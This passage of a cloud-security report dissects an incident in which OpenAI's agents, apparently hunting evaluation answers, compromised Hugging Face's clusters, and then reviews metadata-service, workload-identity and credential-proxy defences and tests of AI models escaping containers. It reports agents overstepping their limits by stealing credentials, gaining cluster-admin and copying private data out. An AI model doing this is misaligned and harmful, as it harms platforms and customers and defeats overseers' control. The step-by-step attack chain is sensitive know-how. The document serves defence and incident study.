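No hostile code had run at this point. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, described both of the agents' entry routes as code execution, but its later timeline shows that this one only read files. A sandbox that monitors for hostile programs would not have detected it, because the worker was doing its normal job.

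Hugging Face allowed the worker to fetch data only from approved web addresses. This rule had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to make the worker contact the metadata service, but it did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

The second entry route did let the agents run code. The software that read a dataset's configuration treated part of it as a template, which is text that can contain instructions, and carried out any it found. The agents used this flaw to run commands on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count.

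They sent those commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face. The compromised workers checked it every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. A worker has to contact Hugging Face's own services to do its job, so egress controls that blocked only outside addresses would not have stopped this traffic.

In this design, one program read files from strangers while holding credentials for production systems. Hugging Face could instead have opened each dataset in a sandbox that contained only that dataset, with a separate program outside to deliver the data and collect the rows. The first flaw would then have returned nothing of value, and the second would have given the agents control only of a sandbox holding a dataset they had written themselves.

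By Delinea's rule, a flaw that lets someone read a program's files exposes at least every credential the program holds. A platform can work out this exposure before anyone finds the flaw.

### The node's cloud identity

Code on a worker could reach the metadata service of the worker's node and obtain temporary credentials for the node's service identity. Wiz had found the same weakness in Hugging Face's model-hosting cluster in 2024. Hugging Face said it had resolved the issues, but the fix evidently did not extend to the dataset workers.

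OpenAI describes one agent that used the node's identity to authenticate to the cluster. The agent could read the entries for that node and its own pod, but the cluster denied its requests to list other resources or read secrets.

Amazon's cloud also refused every request to change Hugging Face's resources. The agents had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which would have changed nothing even with permission, but the refusals still show that the node's role was read-only.

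Hugging Face had not limited where the node's credentials worked, and the agents used stolen copies from addresses at two hosting companies. Requests made with a node's credentials should normally come from that node. Blocking pods from the metadata service would have kept the worker from getting the credentials. Restricting the credentials to Hugging Face's own network would have made stolen copies useless elsewhere.

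### The node itself

A Kubernetes node has to give each pod it runs a token for that pod's service identity, so the cluster lets the node request those tokens. The agents, acting as the node, requested tokens for the storage driver, which connects pods to their storage. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.

The storage driver had much more power than the dataset worker. Its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. The agents used this permission to create a privileged pod with a node's whole file system attached, which gave them root on that node. They then started self-replacing pods on eleven nodes, so Hugging Face could not have removed the agents just by deleting pods.

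This was a sandbox escape in which the cluster created the dangerous pod because the request came from an identity with the required permission. The escape did not exploit a flaw in the container software.

Some storage drivers need to start helper pods, but Hugging Face could have refused the request by giving its driver that permission in one namespace instead of the whole cluster. It also had no admission policy, a rule that inspects each new pod before the cluster starts it, to reject privileged pods or pods that attach the node's files. SAP had such a control in 2024, and Wiz's researchers got past it only because it allowed two settings it should have blocked.

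Delinea is right to emphasize credentials, but its count overstates their role. It describes the intrusion as twelve steps and says ten of them only read credentials. Its own diagram labels one of those ten as code execution, and none of the twelve is the creation of the privileged pod. A company that protected its credentials perfectly but still let a storage driver start privileged pods would leave an important part of the attack route open.

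SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities, and argues that these recommendations don't change when the attacker is an AI. That seems right, but "short-lived" credentials need to expire sooner than they often do. OpenAI says its agents went from running code in one worker pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a 24-hour token issued at the start would still have been valid at the end.

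### A secret with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. On the evening of 11 July, in a little over an hour, the agents read the cluster's secrets, including one that held 136 keys. In a passage that Delinea quotes, Hugging Face traced everything that followed, that day and the next, to this moment.

Kubernetes controls access to a secret as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of those keys could read the other 135. If Hugging Face had stored each workload's keys in a separate secret, and given each workload access only to its own, a stolen token would have exposed far fewer keys. Separate secrets would have slowed the agents less once they had root on a node, because root can read whatever keys the pods on that node are using. But the agents still couldn't have used that root access to read keys that no pod on the node used.

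One key let devices join Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's machines as if they shared one internal network. Hugging Face had created the key for automated build machines, so any device that joined with it could reach the internal build systems. The agents used it to enrol devices 181 times, mostly from a sandbox at another company. Nearly all of these enrolments would have failed if the key had worked only once or only for known machines.

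The agents also used the VPN to get past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that they then used another stolen key to download four private code repositories. They also collected cloud credentials, tokens for Hugging Face's messaging platform and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

The stolen material included a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems used to mark access tokens as genuine. A stolen token expires and carries fixed permissions, but the holder of a signing key can make new tokens at will, and other systems will accept them. Delinea recommends keeping such keys inside a separate signing service. An intruder could still request a token from that service, but the service could refuse or record the request, and the intruder could no longer get new tokens once cut off from it.

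Six minutes after gaining root on the node, the agents also used the permanent password from the worker's settings to enter an internal database. Hugging Face's logs showed no changes to the database and no bulk copying from it.

### A connector credential shared between clusters

The secret with 136 keys also contained the credential for a connector, an internal service that managed access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential in different clusters and placed it in Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. Delinea quotes Hugging Face's acknowledgment that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere."

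According to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, a single request to the connector returned a catalogue with the address and security certificate of each cluster it served, so the agents did not have to search for the other clusters. OpenAI puts the number of entries at about 54. The agents then gained cluster administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

At SAP, Wiz's researchers took over one shared cluster. Dividing a platform into many clusters should limit that kind of damage, because each has its own control plane and an administrator of one has no authority over the others. Hugging Face's connector removed most of this protection because one credential gave the same authority across clusters.

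If each cluster had used a separate credential, the agents would have gained administrator rights only on clusters where they already had root on a node. The connector could also have had fewer permissions than a full administrator and shown callers only the clusters they were allowed to use. Separate credentials would have helped the investigators too, because when every cluster uses the same one, they cannot tell from a log entry which cluster an intruder stole it from.

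Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about how many clusters the agents administered. According to Delinea's account of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents administered two clusters within the first second, and the same signs of access appeared on every cluster that accepted the credential, most of which the agents reached. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another, but elsewhere in the same report it describes administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters.

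The most likely explanation is that the two companies counted different things. Hugging Face can see every cluster that accepted the credential, whereas OpenAI seems to have counted what its investigators could confirm the agents did. For example, OpenAI describes the access to the first cluster as a read-only inventory, which may refer to how the agents used the credential rather than what it allowed. Hugging Face's broader count is the better measure of blast radius because it shows where the agents could have acted.

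### Which customer data the agents read

According to Delinea, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets containing solutions to benchmark problems. OpenAI does not give a total but describes four sets of private or protected data, two of them from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

| Data | Amount | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A private CyberGym archive | 16 MB | Encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset |
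| A private CyberGym file in a user's account | 731 MB | Downloaded it to a container at another company, then to OpenAI's research systems |
| A private dataset that OpenAI does not name | A small subset of its rows | Copied the rows into a public dataset |
| A model evaluation dataset | Ten protected rows | Read them with a credential stolen from a worker |

The published details do not show how these four match Hugging Face's five. OpenAI ties only the largest file to a particular user's account.

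In two of the thefts, copies of private data ended up in public datasets, where strangers could have found them. The CyberGym archive was encrypted, but OpenAI does not mention encryption for the copied rows. The public dataset that the agents used to control the workers also received temporary cloud credentials and some results from the internal database. OpenAI does not report that anyone else downloaded this material.

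Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean.

The impact on customers was small considering that the agents had administrator rights on several clusters. This was partly because the agents were looking for answers to their evaluation and had no use for most customers' data. An attacker who wanted to steal private models or blackmail their owners would have used the same access differently, so the five datasets are a poor measure of what the platform had exposed.

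### What held at Hugging Face and at Modal

Some of Hugging Face's boundaries stopped the agents. The agents had collected production database credentials but never reached the main production database behind the website. That database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, and the agents' two attempts timed out. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations against the company's credential store and the clusters' encryption keys.

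Delinea concludes that the controls someone had deliberately narrowed held without anyone having to notice the attack in time. The evidence supports this, although two failed connections are a weak test of those controls.

The agents also attacked a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer ran a CyberGym application on Modal that accepted requests without a login. According to OpenAI, the agents exploited the application and obtained root in the customer's container, but Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

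At both Modal and Hugging Face, the agents took over a program that processed input from strangers. At Modal, this gave them control of one customer's container and whatever that customer had put in it. At Hugging Face, they went on to reach the node, the cluster's secrets and other clusters, because the worker was part of the company's own production system and could access the company's credentials.

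Modal's isolation held in this incident, but it was not tested as hard as Hugging Face's internal systems, which limits the comparison. The agents used Modal's machine mainly as a base for attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not describe a serious attempt to break out of it.

Isolation also did not protect organizations outside the platform. The agents used the container's open internet access to contact other companies' services, relay their traffic and join Hugging Face's VPN. The platform's boundary mattered most to Modal's customers, but Hugging Face's main exposure was through that internet access. Egress control that allowed the application to contact only the addresses it needed would have made the container much less useful to the agents.

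### Other differences between the two accounts

Hugging Face saw the attack in its logs, and OpenAI had records of what its agents tried and received. Their accounts agree on the main route but differ on the number of clusters and several other details.

| Question | Hugging Face's timeline, as Delinea relates it | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agents first run commands on a worker? | By 10:10 on 11 July | At 16:07 that day |
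| How did they read the connector's credential? | With root on a node and tokens for more powerful identities | With a worker's own token |
| What did they read with tokens they had forged? | Only their own private datasets | The 731 MB file in a user's account |
| What happened in the build system? | Execution policies blocked the attack they were attempting | They got a build job to contact an outside address, but their change never reached production |

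The difference in timing probably doesn't matter. Each company lists the first command it could recover or confirm, so the earlier time is likely to be more accurate. The figure of under 13 hours holds with either time, because the agents used the connector at 22:43 the same day, according to Hugging Face's timeline.

The disagreement about the connector's credential matters more to anyone copying the repairs. If the agents needed the node's identity to reach the credential, blocking the metadata service would have interrupted the attack. If a worker's ordinary token could read the secret, the agents could have skipped the node, and Hugging Face would also have needed to narrow the worker's permissions. OpenAI may have described the token imprecisely, but platform operators should assume that both routes existed.

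OpenAI's account of the forged tokens deserves more weight because it specifies the file and the method, and OpenAI published it after Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face's statement covers only what the company had observed by then. The two statements about the build system can both be true, since a job that contacts an outside address proves that code ran, but code can run without altering the company's software.

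### The alert that did not reach on-call staff

Hugging Face's alert system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. It connected several ambiguous signals into what the company called "a coherent attack signal" (quoted by Anzenna). But it did not rate the alert as critical, so it did not notify the on-call team.

The agents moved between clusters over a weekend, when fewer people would have been watching. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as acknowledging that the failure cost "precious time in the response". Staff identified the dataset software as the way in and cut off access on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents entered production.

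A faster response could have prevented much of the theft, though perhaps not the takeover of the clusters, which was complete by early Sunday. OpenAI says the 731 MB file was downloaded on Sunday and the source code just after midnight on Monday. Someone who answered a call on Saturday night, shut down the dataset workers and revoked the VPN key would have had a reasonable chance of stopping both downloads.

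Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The agents had encoded much of what they took. After the investigators worked out how to decode it, they found roughly four times as many secrets as their first automated search had. A company that revoked only the credentials from the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

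Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion.

### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It then blocked every pod from accessing the metadata service, which is sensible because the 2024 repair had not covered the dataset workers.

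The company also tightened admission controls on its clusters, shut down the connector and began rebuilding it. To avoid the same problem, the rebuilt connector will need a separate, limited credential for each cluster, because a new shared credential would give as much access as the old one.

Hugging Face switched workloads that still relied on stored keys to *workload identity*, in which the platform gives each workload its own temporary credentials. A flaw like the first one should then expose fewer permanent keys. As with Google's agent identity, each workload's permissions still have to be narrow.

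Hugging Face committed to enforcing more strictly where credentials can be used and to flagging tokens that appear in unexpected places. These measures address the agents' repeated tactic of presenting node credentials, the VPN key and the pods' Amazon keys from machines that should not have had them. The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

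Replacing credentials was the most laborious repair. Hugging Face replaced VPN keys, cloud keys, database passwords, signing keys and other credentials across its infrastructure, even on clusters that the agents had never accessed. As a precaution, it also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster. Delinea attributes this to the original design, because when many systems share long-lived credentials, a company cannot prove which systems an intruder did not reach and has to treat them all as exposed.

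Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. There is good reason to follow that advice, because the agents had found 14 tokens that users had exposed in a public dataset before the attack began.

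## Keeping cloud credentials away from untrusted code

Hostile code obtained credentials from a metadata service on Vertex AI, on AgentCore and in two separate incidents at Hugging Face. Platform designers can restrict access to that service, give each workload its own identity, limit what each credential allows, and keep secrets out of the sandbox. Restricting access comes first, because limiting a workload's credential achieves little if the same code can still fetch the machine's broader one.

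### Amazon's two metadata services

Amazon's original metadata service returns credentials in response to a simple request from the machine. This makes it an easy target for *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets an application to send a request on their behalf. If an application on the machine will fetch an address the attacker chooses and show them the result, they can get the credentials without running any code there.

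The best-known example is the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One. According to Cloud Security Wire, the bank had misconfigured a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, on one of Amazon's virtual machines. The attacker used the firewall to send a forged request to the metadata service, which returned the credentials of the machine's role. That role had permission to read sensitive storage buckets, which let the attacker download 106 million customer records.

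AWS introduced version 2 of the service the same year. It requires software to obtain a session token with a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use, and to include the token in every request for metadata. A token lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine that requested it. AWS designed these steps to block four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What version 2 does about it |
|---|---|
| A firewall that passes on outsiders' requests | Requires a PUT request, which such firewalls rarely forward |
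| A proxy that passes on outsiders' requests | Refuses a token if the request carries the label that proxies normally add |
| An application open to request forgery | Requires the attacker to send a PUT request and then attach the token, which most such flaws don't allow |
| A machine that forwards network traffic by mistake | Discards the reply containing the token after one network hop |

The last of these relies on the *hop limit*, a counter that every packet of network data carries. Each device that forwards the packet reduces the counter by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero. By default, AWS sets the counter to one for the reply that contains the token, so a program running directly on the machine receives the reply, but the reply is discarded if it has to be forwarded any further.

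AWS's announcement does not mention Capital One, but version 2 of the metadata service would probably have stopped the attack as Cloud Security Wire describes it. It would not have reduced the role's permissions. The main drawback is having to update old software. AWS at first left both versions on and marked each credential with the version that issued it, so that bucket owners could refuse credentials from version 1.

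Version 2 protects much less against an agent's script, because the script already runs on the machine and can send the PUT request and read the token itself, like any legitimate program.

### Blocking the service for each workload

The hop limit can also keep credentials away from containers. A container usually has its own virtual network, so the machine has to forward the reply one more hop to reach it. With version 2 required and the limit set to one, the container never receives a token. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, written for clusters with many tenants, recommends either this setting or a network rule that blocks pods from reaching the service. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* suggests adding the network rule as a second layer and warns that requiring version 2 is not enough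 without the lower limit.

Providers often choose looser defaults so that existing software keeps working. AWS's *IMDSv2* says that machines running Amazon Linux 2023 require version 2 but have a hop limit of two, which allows containers to use the service. The hosting platform Convox sets the limit at three and leaves version 1 available. Convox's *imds_http_hop_limit* says the limit has no effect on version 1 requests, so a customer has to change both settings. Version 1 is becoming less of a problem because new types of Amazon machine support only version 2, according to Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025). But a buyer who knows only that a provider requires version 2 cannot tell whether a tenant's container can obtain the machine's credentials.

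Blocking access to the metadata service breaks any pod that relied on the machine's role until the pod has its own identity. The operator can't turn the service off entirely, because some of the node's own components need it. The hop limit also doesn't stop pods that share the machine's network directly (host networking), so AWS recommends forbidding host networking for untrusted pods. None of these measures help once code has escaped onto the node, or where each microVM has its own metadata service inside the sandbox.

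Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, runs a substitute metadata server on every node when a customer turns on its workload identity feature. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* says that this server intercepts pods' requests, so pods can no longer reach the machine's own metadata service. A pod that asks for credentials gets those of its own identity. Pods that use host networking are an exception here as well.

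Microsoft has gone furthest in changing the metadata service itself. Its older service rejected forwarded requests but remained "open to all processes on the VM", according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*. In November 2025 it released the Metadata Security Protocol, designed partly for machines that run untrusted code on someone else's behalf. Microsoft says a trusted program on the machine identifies which process sent each request, checks that process against a list of permitted callers and adds a cryptographic signature to the request. The metadata service refuses unsigned requests, so code can't use it by bypassing the trusted program.

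*Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) describes metadata access as "locked down by default", which customers could misunderstand. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, the trusted program still approves requests from every user on the machine unless the customer writes a stricter list, so a customer who only turns the protocol on would probably still be giving credentials to an agent's script. Shaik recommends starting in audit mode to see which programs use the service, then writing the list and enforcing it. The protocol does not yet support some common versions of Linux, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.

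### An identity for each pod

A pod that can no longer use the machine's identity may still need to read a file or write to a database. Workload identity, one of Hugging Face's fixes after the July 2026 attack, gives the pod its own temporary credentials.

AWS's *Identity and Access Management* describes how a pod gets credentials in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The cluster creates and signs a token that names the pod's service account, its namespace and the service that should accept the token. It then places the token in a file inside the pod. When a program in the pod first calls an Amazon service, AWS's library sends the token to a central token service, which checks the signature and whether the requested role trusts that service account. If both checks pass, the token service returns temporary credentials for the role.

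The role should name the exact service account, namespace and cluster that may use it. If it names only the namespace, any pod there can take the role. In a newer version called Pod Identity, a helper program on each node arranges the exchange, and AWS tags the credentials with the cluster, namespace and pod.

With workload identity, an intruder who takes over one program gets only that program's permissions. At Hugging Face, the compromised dataset worker would have had access only to what it needed for previews. But AWS warns that a pod with its own identity can still use the machine's role, so adding workload identity without blocking the metadata service leaves the pod with all the access it had before. An intruder with root on a node can also collect the tokens of every pod on that node.

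Google Cloud treats two pods as the same identity if their clusters belong to the same project and their namespaces and service accounts have the same names. Someone who controls one cluster could therefore create a matching namespace and service account and gain the access granted to pods in another cluster. Google Cloud advises keeping mutually untrusted clusters in separate projects or making sure that their namespaces have different names.

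Kubernetes also gives each pod a token for the cluster's control plane by default. These tokens nominally expire after an hour, but AWS says its clusters accept them for up to 90 days to avoid breaking old software. A sandbox that runs an agent's scripts rarely needs to talk to the control plane, and operators can turn this token off.

Workload identity becomes harder to manage as the number of workloads grows, and an agent platform can have a very large number. An AWS account can hold at most 5,000 roles. Google allows a project 6,000 token exchanges a minute, and its substitute metadata server takes a few seconds to start answering a new pod. A platform that starts a sandbox for every question has to allow for that delay, or the agent's first request may fail.

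Some platforms give each agent run its own identity. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that issues each agent a certificate when it starts and deletes the agent's identity when it stops. By default, an idle agent stops after five minutes.

### One folder for one hour

If the same kind of pod serves every tenant, its role has to cover every tenant's data, even when it has a workload identity. The platform can narrow the credential again at the moment it issues it. AWS does this with a *session policy*, a list of permissions attached to one temporary credential. The credential then allows only what appears in both lists:

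permissions of the credential = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

A session policy can therefore take permissions away but never add any, as AWS notes.

Suppose a software company runs a sales agent on Google Cloud for the retailer and many other tenants, and keeps each tenant's files in a separate folder of one storage bucket. In a careless setup, the script uses the machine's service identity, which can read and write every bucket in the project.

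The company can limit access more tightly with the method in Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*. A program called a *token broker* runs outside the sandbox and holds an ordinary token with access to the whole bucket. When the retailer's session starts, the broker takes the retailer's name from the verified login and writes a rule that allows only reading files in the retailer's sales folder in that bucket. It exchanges its own token for one restricted by the rule, and gives the sandbox only the new token.

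| | Machine-wide role | Narrowed token |
|---|---|---|
| Files the script can read | Every tenant's, and any others in the project | The retailer's sales figures |
| Files it can change or delete | The same | None |
| Other cloud services | Any that the role covers | None |
| How long access lasts | As long as the code can ask for new credentials | Up to an hour, unless the broker issues another |

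Google's condition compares the beginning of each file's name, so a rule for names that start with "customer-a" would also match the files of a customer called "customer-ab". Ending the folder's name with a slash, as in "customer-a/", avoids this. Listing a folder's contents needs an extra condition, because Google treats it as a request about the bucket. Without that condition, the agent can't list its files, and a developer might respond by giving it access to the whole bucket.

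Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* says that these boundaries work only for Cloud Storage. For other services, the company would need several service accounts with different permissions. AWS's session policies cover more services, but *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* says that each policy is limited to 2,048 characters and attached to a Kubernetes service account. A pool of identical pods that serve different tenants in turn would therefore still need a broker. AWS's *Implement SaaS tenant isolation for Amazon S3* describes a design for one, called a "token vending machine".

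On AWS, a platform can also label both the credential and the data with a tenant's name and allow access only when the labels match. According to AWS, one role can then serve any number of tenants. However, not every Amazon service supports the labels, and Pod Identity can't combine them with session policies.

AWS lets a role's credentials last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, or at most one hour if one role was used to obtain another. Shorter lifetimes require more frequent exchanges, which add delay. Google reduces this delay by letting a broker produce tokens with narrower permissions itself for a period, instead of contacting Google's servers for each one.

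Even with the narrowed token, a hostile script can copy the retailer's sales figures, and it can send the token elsewhere for someone to use until it expires. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds the broad token and will issue a token for any tenant's folder to anyone who misleads it about who is asking. LangSmith's run records allowed the same mistake about who was asking.

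### The credential proxy

Many outside services don't offer narrow, temporary credentials. A code host or payment company may issue a key that works until someone cancels it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) notes that an agent holding such a key can "both use and reveal" it. A *credential proxy* lets the agent use the key without holding it, by adding the key to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox.

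Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the container company does this in its sandboxes for agents. Suppose an agent wants to read a list of bug reports from a code host:

1. The agent's script sends the request with a placeholder where the key should be. The placeholder is the only "key" in the sandbox.
2. A proxy on the host machine intercepts the request and checks whether its destination matches a service that the user has configured.
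3. The proxy looks up the real key on the host and overwrites the placeholder with it.
4. The proxy forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The code host sees a normal request with a valid key, and its reply goes back to the script.

The check in the second step has to be strict. Otherwise, code could send the key to an attacker's server by getting the proxy to add it to a request. The proxy must also read and change encrypted traffic, so the sandbox has to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a product that creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, keeps it in memory and destroys it when the sandbox closes. That limits the damage if someone steals the authority, but the proxy can still read everything the agent sends through it, including customers' data.

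Some evidence suggests that proxies hide keys as intended. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a sandbox whose keys stayed in an outside vault. A request from the sandbox to GitHub succeeded under the account's identity, although the code had supplied no key. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 common credential locations found no secrets. All 16 of the study's tests had the expected result. The study was small and covered only one arrangement, and finding no key in the usual places is weaker evidence than surviving a determined attack.

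The larger limitation, which LangSmith's tool server also had, is that an attacker who can't read a key can still use it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in health care, puts a proxy beside each agent and acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy. If the key behind the proxy can be used to delete code repositories, the attacker can delete them for as long as they control the sandbox. They lose that ability when the sandbox closes, which is an improvement over a stolen key.

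The attacker can also send data out through a service the proxy permits, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a public dataset on Hugging Face. Docker overwrites the key, which helps a little because code can't easily use the attacker's own account there. But the code could still publish the data from the victim's account.

Rules at the proxy can reduce this misuse. *Caging the Agents* limits the number, destinations and size of requests. Jin and colleagues would go further and give the agent permission for particular actions, such as reading a bug report, instead of general use of the key. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation but don't report results. Writing such rules takes work because someone has to decide which actions each agent needs at each service.

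Several agent platforms now document some form of this defence. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes the one LangChain introduced for LangSmith's sandboxes in May 2026. Cloudflare announced an outbound proxy for Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents the same month, in a post that sysdesign-wiki quotes. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, protects only some credentials this way.

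| Platform | Where the secret goes | What the sandbox still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | A proxy on the host overwrites the placeholder | The placeholder |
| LangSmith | A proxy adds it at the network layer, with rules on destinations and credentials specific to each user | No long-lived secrets for services behind the proxy |
| Claude Managed Agents on Cloudflare | An outbound proxy adds it to requests | None of the secrets that the proxy adds |
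| NVIDIA OpenShell | A router outside the sandbox adds the key for the AI model | Credentials for other services, such as code hosts |
| Agyn | The platform gives it only to the container that needs it, usually one running a tool | No secrets in the agent's own container |

OpenShell's arrangement protects the key whose misuse would run up charges, but a stolen code-host token could do a company more harm. Containers in an Agyn pod share a local network connection, as do the proxy and agent in *Caging the Agents*. Designs that put the secret in the same pod as the agent must not combine raw network access with unencrypted traffic, which together exposed Replicate's queue.

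*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the delay for a more elaborate broker, which checks a signed certificate and the current state of the system before each change. It added 28.2 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to changes in AWS's firewall rules, for estimated totals of about 41 and 222 milliseconds. Both delays are small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond, although the longer one would become noticeable when an agent makes hundreds of calls. A proxy that only adds a key does less and should be faster.

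*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes replacing copyable keys with keys held in hardware that doesn't release them. Each agent would have a separate key for each service, and a person would sign a statement of what the agent may do. Some actions would also need a person's approval. The design builds on existing login standards, but outside services would have to accept it, so proxies will probably still be needed for some time.

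### Detecting and revoking stolen credentials

A platform knows where its sandboxes run, so a sandbox's credentials should normally be used only from those machines. In both Sonrai's AgentCore test and the attack on Hugging Face, they were used from elsewhere. Blocking requests from unexpected places is better than only sending an alert, because it works even if nobody is watching. Neither will catch code that uses the credentials from inside the sandbox.

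Logs are more useful when each workload has its own identity. If forty agents share a role, an investigator can't easily tell which one read a file, although the tags that AWS adds to Pod Identity credentials can identify the pod. AWS also logs which version of the metadata service issued a credential. On a platform that has moved entirely to version 2, a credential from version 1 means that someone has missed a machine or changed its settings. Amazon's Kubernetes clusters also mark requests that use a pod's token more than an hour after it was issued. The cause is usually outdated software, but the token could have been stolen.

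Decoy credentials can reveal an intruder who is searching for keys. The operator creates a key with no permissions, leaves it where an intruder would look, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. The Kubernetes secret with 136 keys at Hugging Face would have been a good place for one, since the agents tried many of the keys they found. Decoys are less reliable inside an agent's sandbox, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task may try a key it finds and set off a false alarm. An intruder who takes credentials straight from the metadata service may never touch the decoy.

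After detecting a theft, the operator has to cancel the stolen credential, which can be difficult even if the credential is temporary. AWS can take up to ten seconds to apply a new session policy to a pod, and the policy affects only credentials issued after that, so a stolen credential keeps its old permissions until it expires. To stop it sooner, an administrator can remove permissions from the role itself or add a rule that rejects every credential issued for the role before a certain time. Both methods act quickly, but they also interrupt legitimate workloads that share the role, which is another reason to give each workload its own role.

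With a proxy, the operator can cut off one sandbox without changing the key, because the sandbox never had it. If the key does need replacing, Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, says its proxy starts using a new one within a minute. Whichever method the operator uses, they first have to block the hostile code's access to the metadata service, broker or proxy. Otherwise the code can request a new credential as soon as the old one stops working.

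## Separating customers from one another and from the control plane

Narrow credentials limit what hostile code can do from inside its sandbox. If the code escapes onto the host machine, it may find other tenants' sandboxes, the machine's own identity and a connection to the control plane. Platform designers can make escapes rarer with a stronger sandbox, and they can divide the platform so that each machine can reach fewer tenants and systems.

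### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A program opens files and uses the network through requests to the kernel called *system calls*. A container's restrictions are settings in the kernel it shares with other containers on the same machine. They hide other programs' files and processes, limit the container's use of the processor and memory, and can block some system calls.

The Stack describes a talk from 1 July 2026 in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, compared containers with gVisor and microVMs. gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, intercepts many of a container's system calls before they reach the host's kernel, so an attacker may have to take over gVisor and then exploit the host. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs because the only way out of one is through the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its disk and network card.

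| Technology | What neighbours share | What a flaw exposes | Start time and density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and hardware | A kernel flaw can expose the whole machine | Starts almost as fast as an ordinary program, and many fit on a machine |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind gVisor, and the hardware | A flaw in gVisor exposes the host's kernel to attack | Starts quickly and packs densely, but slows programs that make many system calls |
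| MicroVM | The host's virtualisation software and hardware | A flaw in the microVM's kernel exposes that microVM; one in the virtualisation software can expose the machine | Has to start a kernel and set aside memory for it, so fewer fit |

A platform can shorten the wait for a microVM by starting some in advance or restoring them from a saved copy. It must make that copy before any tenant uses the microVM, or the copy may carry one tenant's data to the next. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes DeltaBox, a research system that saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Bhardwaj argued that security should come before speed: "System tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches."

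### How sandboxes have held up in tests

The most systematic measurements concern containers with known weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 18 tasks. Each task ran in a container or pod to which the researchers had added a dangerous setting, an excessive permission or a known software flaw. The researchers told the models to escape but not which weakness to look for. To succeed, a model had to read a file on the host machine.

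Two leading models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped the sandbox in about half of their attempts. They did well on tasks that an expert would finish within half an hour, most of which involved careless settings. Each succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty, and neither solved any of the hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

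Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. It had 40 times as much text to work with as the earlier models, which explains some of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the model had damaged the sandbox, which then stopped responding.

These results show that a capable agent will probably find a careless setting or a missing update. They don't measure how well a fully patched, tightly configured container would resist escape, because every container tested had a deliberate weakness. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

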